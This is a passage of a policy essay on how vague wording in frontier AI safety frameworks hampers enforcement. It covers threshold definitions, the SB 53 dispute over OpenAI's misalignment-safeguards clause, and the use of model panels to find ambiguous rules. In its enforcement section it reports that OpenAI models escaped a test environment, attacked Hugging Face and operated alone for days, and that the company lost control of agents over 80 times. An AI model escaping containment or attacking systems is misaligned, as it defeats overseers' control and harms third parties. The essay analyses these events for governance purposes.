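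Even with good estimates for every stage, developers would still have to choose whether to measure the relative or the absolute increase in risk. The formula multiplies the stages' probabilities together, so raising the chance of successful planning from 40% to 80% doubles the chance of the whole attack, even if that chance only goes from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. A threshold of "2 times" would count this as a large effect, but a threshold based on expected deaths might not. Anterola and colleagues address this by requiring the improvement to come from the practical stages, for which the estimates don't yet exist. The companies can therefore agree on wording for biology before anyone knows how to apply it. For cyber, they have a workable test but disagree on the threshold.

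### SaferAI's scores for 12 frameworks

The most detailed comparison of the frameworks' contents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI. It scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

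Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta did best with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company specified both a severity of harm and the probability of that harm it would accept.

Developers that put numbers on severity chose different ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework, like SB 53, covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people and did $5 billion of damage would meet all of these thresholds except the Preparedness Framework's, so OpenAI's two frameworks would classify it differently. Anthropic uses "catastrophic"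 in its plain meaning, with existential threats as an example, and leaves the statutory definitions to its compliance documents.

SaferAI's scores need the same scrutiny as any other assessor's. One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, a second scored governance, and two others reviewed everything. Stelling and colleagues revised the scores until few disagreements remained. They acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could differ, but do not report how often the reviewers disagreed at first, so readers can't calculate kappa. They published a reason and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores, so a second team could rescore a random 100 without seeing the original scores.

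Small differences between companies therefore mean little. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since the other two assessments also consider research and model documentation. The scores also depend on the weights, which give each of the four groups a quarter of the total. Without the governance group, Meta and Google DeepMind would tie at 23%, and OpenAI would overtake Anthropic by 33% to 29%.

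Stelling and colleagues also calculate that a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 51%, which suggests that much higher scores are already possible. This figure is probably too low, because their best-practice score for risk analysis is 28%, the same as OpenAI's own score, even though other companies beat OpenAI on several risk analysis criteria.

The scores also don't measure whether companies agree about what is dangerous. A company can earn points for a clear threshold even if it is far too high, and two companies with equal scores might act on entirely different AI models. The assessment is also out of date for Anthropic because it covers version 2.2 of the company's policy, which has since been rewritten as version 3.

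### Whether developers need different thresholds

Developers have some good reasons to set different thresholds. A company that releases its model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot later withdraw access or stop users from removing safeguards, while a company that keeps a model for its own staff can do both. But that is a better reason for different safeguards than for different definitions of a dangerous capability. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview attempted the same simulated attack, which tested the same capability regardless of who had built the model.

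Companies may set different thresholds for dangerous capabilities because they offer different products. A researcher can test this by describing the same model to staff at several companies, first as an internal tool, then as a public service and finally as a free download. If the companies agree on the threshold for each version, their products explain why their existing thresholds differ. If they still disagree, they define the danger differently or accept different amounts of risk.

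A stronger reason is that the science is immature. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it structures its recommendations around strong arguments for safety instead. It admits that under this approach, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. This caution seems right for biology, because a precise number would imply knowledge nobody has. For cybersecurity, developers could already adopt a shared test as a minimum and still act earlier if other evidence worried them.

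Companies also want room to revise, and Anthropic's record suggests that a precise policy can still be flexible. Anthropic released four updates to version 3.0 between February and July 2026. The first clarified a phrase about AI doubling "the rate of progress". Readers had pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic had meant progress in capabilities. It could correct the wording within six weeks because the claim was specific enough for readers to notice the ambiguity.

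Revision can also weaken a commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. That may be true, but the argument concerns what a company should do after a model crosses a threshold, which developers could disagree about even if they agreed on when a model has crossed one.

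## How disagreement limits enforcement

A threshold binds a developer only if someone else can show that the developer crossed it and failed to act. California has had a law for this since January 2026, and the first public attempt to invoke the law became a dispute over one clause.

On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High for cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had broken SB 53 by not applying safeguards its own framework required. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" with the law and thought the Midas Project had misread the framework.

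### One clause and two readings

The clause is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that describes the risk and lists the safeguards for each capability threshold. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards include "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", followed by "for large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to contain a model that deceives its developers or works against them.

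The risk column describes models that could bypass sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", roughly the ability to carry out a whole cyberattack without human direction. The safeguards column doesn't include this autonomy condition.

The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally, so that a High rating and large-scale internal use are enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI read the two columns together. In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy. The two readings differ only for a model that has High cyber capability but lacks long-range autonomy, and OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex was such a model.

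Several outsiders saw no ambiguity. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, told his followers that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, cites two other commentators who agreed with Calvin. They all commented after the dispute had begun. AI Lab Watch's summary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is better evidence because it predates the dispute. It links High cyber capability to misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but it reflects only one reader's interpretation and includes the qualifier "probably".

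OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the framework. A second table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response to long-range autonomy, for models rated High in any category. If autonomy were irrelevant, a report would have been expected for every model rated High in biology, and OpenAI had been releasing such models since July 2025. The Midas Project's reading is still more natural, because the other safeguards in the disputed cell plainly apply without any finding on autonomy.

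Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish that the model lacked autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks in a command-line environment. US government testers had seen the model make progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI also used different standards of proof for cyber capability and autonomy. It rated the model High for cyber because it could not rule that level out, but treated the model as not autonomous because it had no evidence of autonomy. If OpenAI had applied the more cautious cyber standard to autonomy as well, its own reading might also have required the safeguards.

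The parties disagreed much less about what OpenAI had done than about what the requirement meant. OpenAI wrote that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The verdict therefore depended almost entirely on how the requirement was interpreted.

A fidelity score would favour OpenAI, which wrote the clause and knows what it meant. But the company published its intended meaning on the day it released the model, when one answer was much more convenient for it than the other. If it had deposited answers to a few vignettes in April 2025, others could check its stated meaning against them.

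### What California and OpenAI did next

In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public finding on the Midas Project's complaint appears to have followed.

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which is its official framework under SB 53. The company kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In the new document, OpenAI replaces the disputed clause with a promise of "appropriate safety mitigations" and describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. It would now be harder to base an SB 53 case on the old clause.

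A second dispute about wording began in July, when two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) quotes experts who thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI's framework tells it to halt development. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that they had, on a plain reading of the framework. But he thought OpenAI could dispute this, because Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the ones in the attack were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions about the threshold.

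The attack also weakened OpenAI's February defence as it applied to later models. These models had reportedly operated alone for days, so both readings of the High clause now seemed to lead to the same conclusion about them, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were.

OpenAI tightened its practice before it rewrote its written requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published in August, describes a two-week pause in some training and a new monitoring system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI now requires that system whenever it trains (by reinforcement learning) or evaluates a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. The requirement applies without a separate finding on autonomy. Days later, OpenAI asked California to make monitoring during development a legal duty, according to *OpenAI asks for more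 regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The state's public action has been about the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). He sued in November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of other incidents.

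The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to comply with its own internal policies, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Its cover cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, although the unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws. A court can decide a nuisance claim without deciding how two columns of a table relate to each other. Whatever the state's reasons, it acted publicly only after an attack, and the meaning of the clause is still unsettled.

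### What an authority can punish

| | SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an authority can punish | Not publishing a framework, not complying with it, misleading statements, unreported incidents | Much the same duties | Breaches of the Act's duties for general-purpose models |
| Who acts | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
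| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Since when | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Who has the last word on meaning | State courts | State courts | EU courts |

Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* gives the same maximum for SB 53. The law has a defence for misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the defence does not cover a failure to comply with the framework. A developer that sincerely misreads its own framework could therefore escape a charge of making misleading statements and still be charged with non-compliance.

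Before any case reaches a court, the developer decides what its text means. Gallagher notes that no independent body settles disputes over meaning before a model ships. Google's framework, for example, calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked whether it had published new risk evaluations, Google replied that the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in to it.

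A safety framework is neither a statute nor a contract, so a court would have to choose how to interpret it, and no court appears to have done so yet. When other rules leave a contract's meaning uncertain, California law sometimes resolves the uncertainty against the party that caused it. Applying that rule would hurt a developer that drafted carelessly. If a judge looked for the drafter's intention instead, OpenAI's note would count for more.

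SB 53 also rewards vague drafting, because it enforces whatever the developer wrote. A company can break a promise to apply safeguards at a stated threshold, but if it promises only "appropriate" safeguards, it can usually argue that it kept its promise. Gallagher makes a similar complaint about the separate document Anthropic wrote for SB 53, which she says defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them.

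The EU's arrangement is less exposed to this problem. The Code of Practice is voluntary, and the duties that can lead to a fine are in the AI Act itself, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission can therefore find that a developer followed its own framework and still broke the law. But it then has to show what the Act requires, which is also uncertain because the Act's wording is broad.

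### Three data-security cases

US courts have not applied these AI laws to a disputed safety framework, but for years they have heard cases about companies' duty to keep data "reasonably" secure. Three decisions show where disagreement about such a duty can cause an authority to lose its case. They are federal and concern other laws, so a California court would not have to follow them on SB 53.

In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Federal Trade Commission sued a hotel group after hackers broke into its network three times and stole the card details of more than 619,000 customers. The statute bans "unfair" practices but doesn't list required security measures. Wyndham argued that it had lacked fair notice, the constitutional requirement that people be able to learn what the law requires before the state punishes them. The appeals court disagreed. Because the judges were interpreting the statute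 themselves, Wyndham was entitled only to notice that its conduct could fall within the statute, not to certainty about the agency's standard. The agency's guidebook and earlier complaints helped provide that notice, and after the second break-in Wyndham had little basis for claiming surprise.

Disagreement among engineers would not have protected Wyndham, because a company that knows half the experts consider its security inadequate has some notice that a court might agree with them. But when an agency asks judges to defer to its reading of a regulation, US courts have sometimes required that the company could have identified that reading with "ascertainable certainty". The agency could fail this test if there is evidence that readers interpreted the regulation differently.

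In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court struck down an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a "reasonably designed" data security program. The FTC had issued the order after a file with data on 9,300 patients became available on a file-sharing network. The court assumed that LabMD had broken the law but found that the order didn't specify what the company had to do or stop doing. The judges imagined a later hearing in which the FTC's expert testified that a reasonable program needed a particular measure and LabMD's expert disagreed. The order would give the court no way to decide between them, and contempt requires clear and convincing proof.

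If a court ordered a lender to make its credit scorer "appropriately robust", the next hearing would face the same disagreement that assessors had in the double audits about whether the system met the requirement. To avoid this, the order would have to name the disturbances to test and the pass mark.

*MD Anderson v. HHS* (2021) concerned a $4.3 million fine that the US health department imposed on a cancer centre after it lost a laptop and two USB drives with unencrypted data on about 35,000 people. Under the HIPAA rules, encryption is "addressable", meaning that an organisation must adopt it if it is reasonable and appropriate, and the rule describes it as "a mechanism" to encrypt data. The department thought the mechanism had to cover these devices. The court found that the centre had a mechanism, even if some staff hadn't used it, and that the rule did not require one that worked everywhere.

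The court also objected that the department had let off other organisations that lost unencrypted devices. An authority whose officials disagree therefore has a legal problem, even if each of their readings is defensible. Any company fined by the stricter office could use the conflicting reviews under New York City's hiring law in its defence. An agency can check for such inconsistency in advance by giving its inspectors the same set of vignettes.

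### When several assessors must agree

Enforcement usually requires more than one person to agree that there was a breach. An auditor may have to report it, the Attorney General's staff have to think it worth suing over, and a judge has to agree. Suppose each of three assessors independently finds a breach with probability 0.6. The probability that all three find one is 0.6³, or 22%. The probability that at least two do is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 65%.

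| Chance that each assessor finds a breach | At least one does | A majority does | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 10% | 1% |
| 60% | 94% | 65% | 22% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

If the first row describes a compliant system and the second a non-compliant one, requiring all three assessors to find a violation would almost never penalize the compliant company, but it would clear the non-compliant one 78% of the time. Acting on any single finding would catch the non-compliant company 94% of the time, but it would also accuse the compliant one 49% of the time. Requiring a majority is a reasonable compromise, but clearer wording reduces errors under all three rules, because it moves each assessor's chance of finding a violation towards 0% for compliant systems and 100% for non-compliant ones.

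Real assessors aren't independent. A judge hears the Attorney General's argument, and the Attorney General picks cases that a judge is likely to accept. If all three always reached the same verdict, the chance of a unanimous finding would be 60%, so the true figure is probably between 22% and 60%. Researchers can estimate it directly with a double audit, by counting how often all the assessors fail the same system.

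Suppose that complying with a duty costs a company 10 and the penalty for ignoring it is 20. With independent assessors and a unanimity rule, the expected penalty for ignoring the duty is about 22% of 20, or 4.3, so ignoring it is cheaper than complying. With a majority rule, the expected penalty is 13, so complying is cheaper, as long as companies that comply are safe from the penalty.

### How much care a company takes

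A company that tries to comply can still be penalised, because it may not know what standard the authority will apply. Richard Craswell and John Calfee modelled this in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), where a company chooses how much care to take without knowing exactly how much the law requires.

Let each unit of care cost 1 and the penalty for falling short be 20. The company believes that the required level is normally distributed around 10. If it takes *x* units of care, its expected cost is:

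*x* + 20 × P(required level > *x*)

If the requirement were certain, the company would take exactly 10 units of care and pay no penalty. When the requirement is uncertain, the company adds care as long as another unit reduces the expected penalty by more than 1.

| Standard deviation of the required level | Care chosen | Chance of a penalty | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
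| 1 | 12.0 | 2% | 12.5 |
| 4 | 14.7 | 12% | 17.1 |
| 8 | 0 | 89% | 17.9 |

Some uncertainty leads the company to take more care than the average requirement demands, because a little extra care greatly reduces the chance of a penalty. At a standard deviation of 8, however, the possible requirements are so spread out that another unit of care never reduces the expected penalty by more than 0.997, slightly less than the unit costs. The company does best to take no care and accept a probable penalty. Care falls abruptly from about 14.5 units to zero when the standard deviation passes roughly 6.

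A larger penalty can restore the incentive. With a penalty of 40 and a standard deviation of 8, the company would take 19.4 units of care, nearly twice the average requirement. That would keep some useful products off the market, and part of the extra effort might go into paperwork that impresses an authority without improving safety.

The model assumes that the authority catches every shortfall and that the company cares only about average cost. It also treats the penalty as fixed, whereas the penalty under SB 53 depends on severity. An agreement study can still estimate the most important number in the model, the company's uncertainty about the enforcer's threshold. A researcher would ask the officials who will enforce a requirement for the lowest level they would accept, then calculate the standard deviation of their answers. Engineers' answers would not provide this estimate, because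 the enforcer's threshold determines whether the company is penalized.

For SB 53, the size of the penalty may matter more than the wording. In the model, a company facing a penalty below 10 takes no care even if the requirement is perfectly clear. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors, which probably comes to far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. Gallagher compares that maximum with a valuation of $730 billion. If the penalty is too small to make a company take care, clearer clauses alone would change little. However, bad publicity, injunctions and private lawsuits add to the effective penalty, and a clear clause makes all of them more likely because outsiders can see the violation for themselves.

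### When vague duties work

Many lawyers would reply that this kind of uncertainty is temporary. Courts and regulators settle the meaning of broad words case by case, as they did with data security. By January 2014 the FTC had announced 50 data security settlements, and companies could read the complaints to learn which practices the agency objected to. After *LabMD*, the agency began writing more specific orders that named safeguards such as staff training and access controls. Over 20 years, it became possible for an engineer to look up what "reasonable" security meant.

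They would add that a precise rule invites evasion. Gallagher gives the example of xAI, whose framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. It later released another model that scored 49%, just under the limit. A duty to make models "appropriately honest" would have been harder to satisfy by a single percentage point. But without the number, outsiders could not have spotted the problem with the first release so easily, and xAI would not have had to argue that coding models were exempt.

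The reply holds when cases are frequent, when authorities publish their reasons, and when many companies have to follow the same text for years. The penalty must also be large enough to keep companies on the careful side of the drop in the model. The AI Act could meet these conditions if the Commission and the national authorities publish enough decisions. New York's law could come closer than California's because it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules before anyone sues.

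Company frameworks meet few of these conditions. Each developer has its own text, so a ruling on OpenAI's clause may give Google no guidance on its own, and OpenAI had replaced the document that mattered for SB 53 within four months of the dispute. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, which keeps cases few. Courts also learn mainly from harm that has already happened. That is tolerable for stolen card numbers, which a bank can replace, but much less tolerable for the catastrophes these frameworks are supposed to prevent.

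Gallagher reports a more modest defence from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good standards. That is a sound reason not to put a benchmark score into a statute, but a developer should still make its own clause clear, because it can rewrite the clause whenever it likes. If the change is material, SB 53 only requires the developer to publish it, with reasons, within 30 days.

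### An agreement study as evidence

An authority could use an agreement study to show that a company had fair notice. For the GPT-5.3-Codex clause, a researcher would recruit safety engineers who had not followed the dispute and give them the framework's tables under the name of a fictional developer. Half would read about a model that is rated High for cyber, widely used inside the company and not autonomous. The other half would read about the same model, except that it is autonomous. Each engineer would say whether the framework requires misalignment safeguards, and why.

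If 80 of 100 engineers in the first group said yes, the 95% interval would run from about 71% to 87%, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that its wording gave no warning. If 50 said yes, the company could fairly call the clause ambiguous, though under the reasoning in *Wyndham* even that split might count as notice that the clause could apply. The second group checks whether engineers are paying attention, since both readings require the safeguards for an autonomous model.

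The study could also correct the judge's intuition. The experiment on insurance terms showed that judges are also prone to false consensus bias, so a judge who finds a clause obvious has weak grounds for thinking that engineers find it obvious.

The weight a court would give a survey of engineers would depend on the legal question. US judges usually decide for themselves what a statute means, and would probably give little weight to engineers' readings of it. They are much more used to surveys in trademark and advertising disputes, where the legal question is how an audience understood something. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) mentions that California's suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. Under the unfair competition law, the state can win on that accusation by showing that the statements were likely to deceive the public.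 A survey on that question would need to sample OpenAI's customers and ordinary readers, not safety engineers.

The other side would attack the survey's sample, question wording and timing. If a party commissions a survey after a dispute begins, it looks like advocacy, and the best-informed engineers will already have read about the case. High agreement also proves less about an individual company if its lawyers had a written reason to read the clause differently. The most persuasive study would predate the dispute, come from a researcher whom neither side pays, and publish its questions before collecting answers. An authority could commission one whenever a large developer publishes a new framework and send the company the results, which would make it harder for the company to claim that it didn't know how others read its text.

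## Finding the unclear words, rewriting them and testing again

A drafter who learns that readers disagree about a clause still has to find and replace the words responsible. Testing every phrase of a long text on engineers would be slow and expensive, but language models can do a first pass cheaply. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) paid less than a cent per verdict in *SpecEval*, their audit of AI companies' published rules for their models' behaviour. At that price, five models could each judge 200 cases three times for under $30.

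How models interpret the requirements also matters, because they now write much of the code that has to comply. If an engineer asks a coding model for a robustness test that satisfies Article 15, and the model writes one that covers only drift, that interpretation goes into the product unless someone notices. Developers also use models during training to judge other models' answers against written rules, so the judge's interpretation of a rule affects how the trained model behaves.

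### A first pass with a panel of models

For Article 15, a researcher could run a panel like this:

1. Write about 200 cases with a model's help. One useful trick is to give it two rival wordings and ask for cases that comply with one and break the other.
2. Have models from several companies judge every case more than once and give reasons.
3. Show them each paragraph both alone and within the whole article.
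4. Rank the cases by disagreement, and read the reasons for the worst ones to find the word responsible.
5. Give engineers the cases that split the models, plus a random sample of those on which the models agreed.

Asking a model which phrases are unclear is quicker than having it simulate readers, but works less well. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 versions of a university policy on speech about harm or violence and took 20 cases from real campus disputes. For each version, 30 Americans said whether it permitted and whether it prohibited each case. The researchers averaged the answers into a number *x* between 0 (prohibited) and 1 (permitted), and scored the disagreement on each case as 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. They then had a model play readers with different backgrounds,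 whose disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the real readers' disagreement. The correlation was much weaker when they asked a model to rate how ambiguous each version was.

Even 0.48 is modest, and if we treat the 20 policies as a sample, its 95% interval runs from barely above zero to about 0.76. A panel can therefore suggest where to look first, but it can't establish that a phrase is clear.

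Step 3 is necessary because the surrounding text changes how models read a rule. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The models judged each conversation against every rule separately and then against all 57 at once. A conversation that breaks any one rule also breaks the set, so both methods should give the same result. The two results conflicted in 40% to 80% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 10% to 30% for sets of two rules.

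The models were nearly always more lenient when given the full set of rules. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but none when given all the rules. Some of this leniency could be sound interpretation, since lawyers also read a provision in light of the provisions around it. Still, a researcher who tests only paragraph 1 of Article 15 may get a different verdict than they would from testing the whole article.

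### Using disagreement to find contradictions

Models can also reveal conflicting rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a manager wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The researchers used the standard deviation of these scores to measure how much the twelve models disagreed.

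Five of the twelve models were from OpenAI, which trains its models to follow its Model Spec. If these five give very different answers and all break the Spec, perhaps no answer can comply. Three models judged the answers, and one of them, o3, was also among the five. By majority vote, the judges found a problem with all five answers in 9.7% of the requests with high disagreement, but in only 0.7% of those with low disagreement. Zhang and colleagues then read examples and found real conflicts. One rule tells models to assume the user's best intentions, while others restrict dangerous information. When a request has both a legitimate and a dangerous use, a helpful answer breaks the safety rules and a refusal breaks the rule about intentions.

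Other patterns suggest other faults:

| The five models' answers | The judges' verdicts | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Very different | All break the rules | Two rules conflict |
| Very different | All comply | The rules don't separate good answers from poor ones |
| Similar | All break the rules | The models share a reading that the text doesn't support, or the text omits something |
| Any | The judges disagree | The wording is unclear |

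The judges often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. Of 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Claude's greater strictness explains less than half of its disagreement with o3, because the two differed on 32.5% of responses while their flag rates were only 12.6 percentage points apart. Strictness explains almost none of the disagreement between o3 and Gemini, which flagged almost equal shares but differed on 23% of responses.

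A user asked for a bank's loan-underwriting algorithm, and the assistant gave a simplified educational example. o3 classified this as financial advice that needed a disclaimer, while Claude rated it compliant. A drafter could resolve this disagreement with one sentence on whether educational examples count as advice. But the number of faults a panel finds depends heavily on how the researcher combines the verdicts. If one judge's objection had been enough to count an answer as bad, the share of high-disagreement requests with five bad answers would have been 49.4% instead of 9.7%.

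Article 15 may contain a similar conflict between accuracy (paragraph 1) and resilience (paragraph 4). Tamponi and colleagues cite batch normalisation, a common training technique that improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack. A researcher could ask several coding models to build a credit scorer that follows both paragraphs, then see whether judges find that every version breaks one of them.

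### Two remedies tried on models

The closest published work to a rewrite and retest of AI rules is He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2026. They measure disagreement on a case by the entropy of the verdicts:

*D* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of readers who gave each verdict, and the sum runs over all the verdicts. If five readers answer yes or no and the logarithms are base 2, *D* is 0 when the readers all agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two.

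He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, and had five open models judge real chatbot conversations against them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations.

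Their first remedy is to keep the rule's wording and instruct every model to interpret it in a particular way, for instance narrowly, broadly or according to one of ten canons from US law. They tested this on 5,000 conversations and the five rules with the most disagreement. For all five, entropy was highest or nearly highest without such an instruction. Many instructions helped with a rule about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit. The weakness of this remedy is that the drafters may not have used the method that readers are given, as with some of the canons in Gluck and Bressman's survey.

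The second remedy is to rewrite the rule. One model proposed new versions, and a second model, playing 12 readers with different methods of interpretation, judged conversations under each version. The researchers kept versions that lowered entropy, then tested them on 5,000 new conversations:

| Original duty | Rewritten duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
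| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

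These are large reductions, but the first three rewrites replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something. Most conversations have nothing to do with torture. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether a cake recipe must "discourage" it, but they will all agree that the recipe doesn't promote it. Much of the improvement may come from asking less of the response. The change is easy to miss. Most of the seven people who reviewed the rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning, and the paper's own discussion of the torture rule swaps the two versions.

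The test used new conversations, but the same model judged the rules both during the rewriting and afterwards, so another model, let alone an engineer, might find them no clearer. The last two rewrites hardly look clearer to a human reader, although their entropy fell by more than 90%. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that readers follow the rulemaker's intent.

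Liao and colleagues extended the method to whole sets of rules in November 2026. Their two best rewrites removed the conflict between rule-by-rule and overall verdicts in 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations, and introduced a conflict in 4.0%. Both added rules about which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. Legislators often write such rules by hand, and they would be a suitable way to handle the possible conflict between accuracy and resilience. But this study, too, used a single model to rewrite, judge and retest.

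*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that He and colleagues' approach treats disagreement as noise. If 85% of conversations divide readers over what benefits humanity, people may really disagree about that, and a rewrite would impose one side's view without debate. This is a good reason to check the drafters' answers first. A rewrite can state what the drafters meant if they all agreed, but if they were split, someone with the authority to decide has to choose.

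### When models agree on the wrong reading

The main danger of a panel is that the models agree with each other but read the requirements differently from the engineers or the drafters. They learned from much of the same data, so they may share the same mistakes. In SpecEval, a user wrote that a friend had swallowed water and was unconscious beside a pool, that nobody else knew CPR and that an ambulance was on its way. Three assistants explained CPR, and all three judges ruled that this broke OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm.

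The judges' reading had a basis in the text, which tells the assistant to try to prevent harm, but also to avoid advice that could injure someone if carried out badly and to offer only generic guidance. Ahmed and colleagues reasonably think the judges followed the rule's wording but missed its purpose. A panel would have scored this case as perfectly clear.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the models with three paid annotators, none of whom had written the rules, on 60 responses. Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02, while between an annotator and a model it ranged from −0.09 to 0.34. They conclude that the models agreed with people at least as well as the people agreed with each other, but this offers little reassurance because the people barely agreed beyond chance. Most responses complied, which also pushes kappa down, so the scores can't show whether the annotators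 understood the rules differently.

Models can agree on a reading the drafters did not intend, so the engineers and drafters should also judge some cases on which the models agreed. If a panel of models is unanimous on 150 of 200 cases and the drafters reject its verdict on 6 of a random 30 of those, the models probably all misread about 30 of the 150. Reviewing only the cases on which the models disagreed would miss these misreadings.

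### Matching the repair to the fault

A drafter who knows why readers disagree can choose a repair:

| Repair | Example for the credit scorer | What it settles | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Robustness" includes resistance to manipulation | What a word covers | Can contain new vague words |
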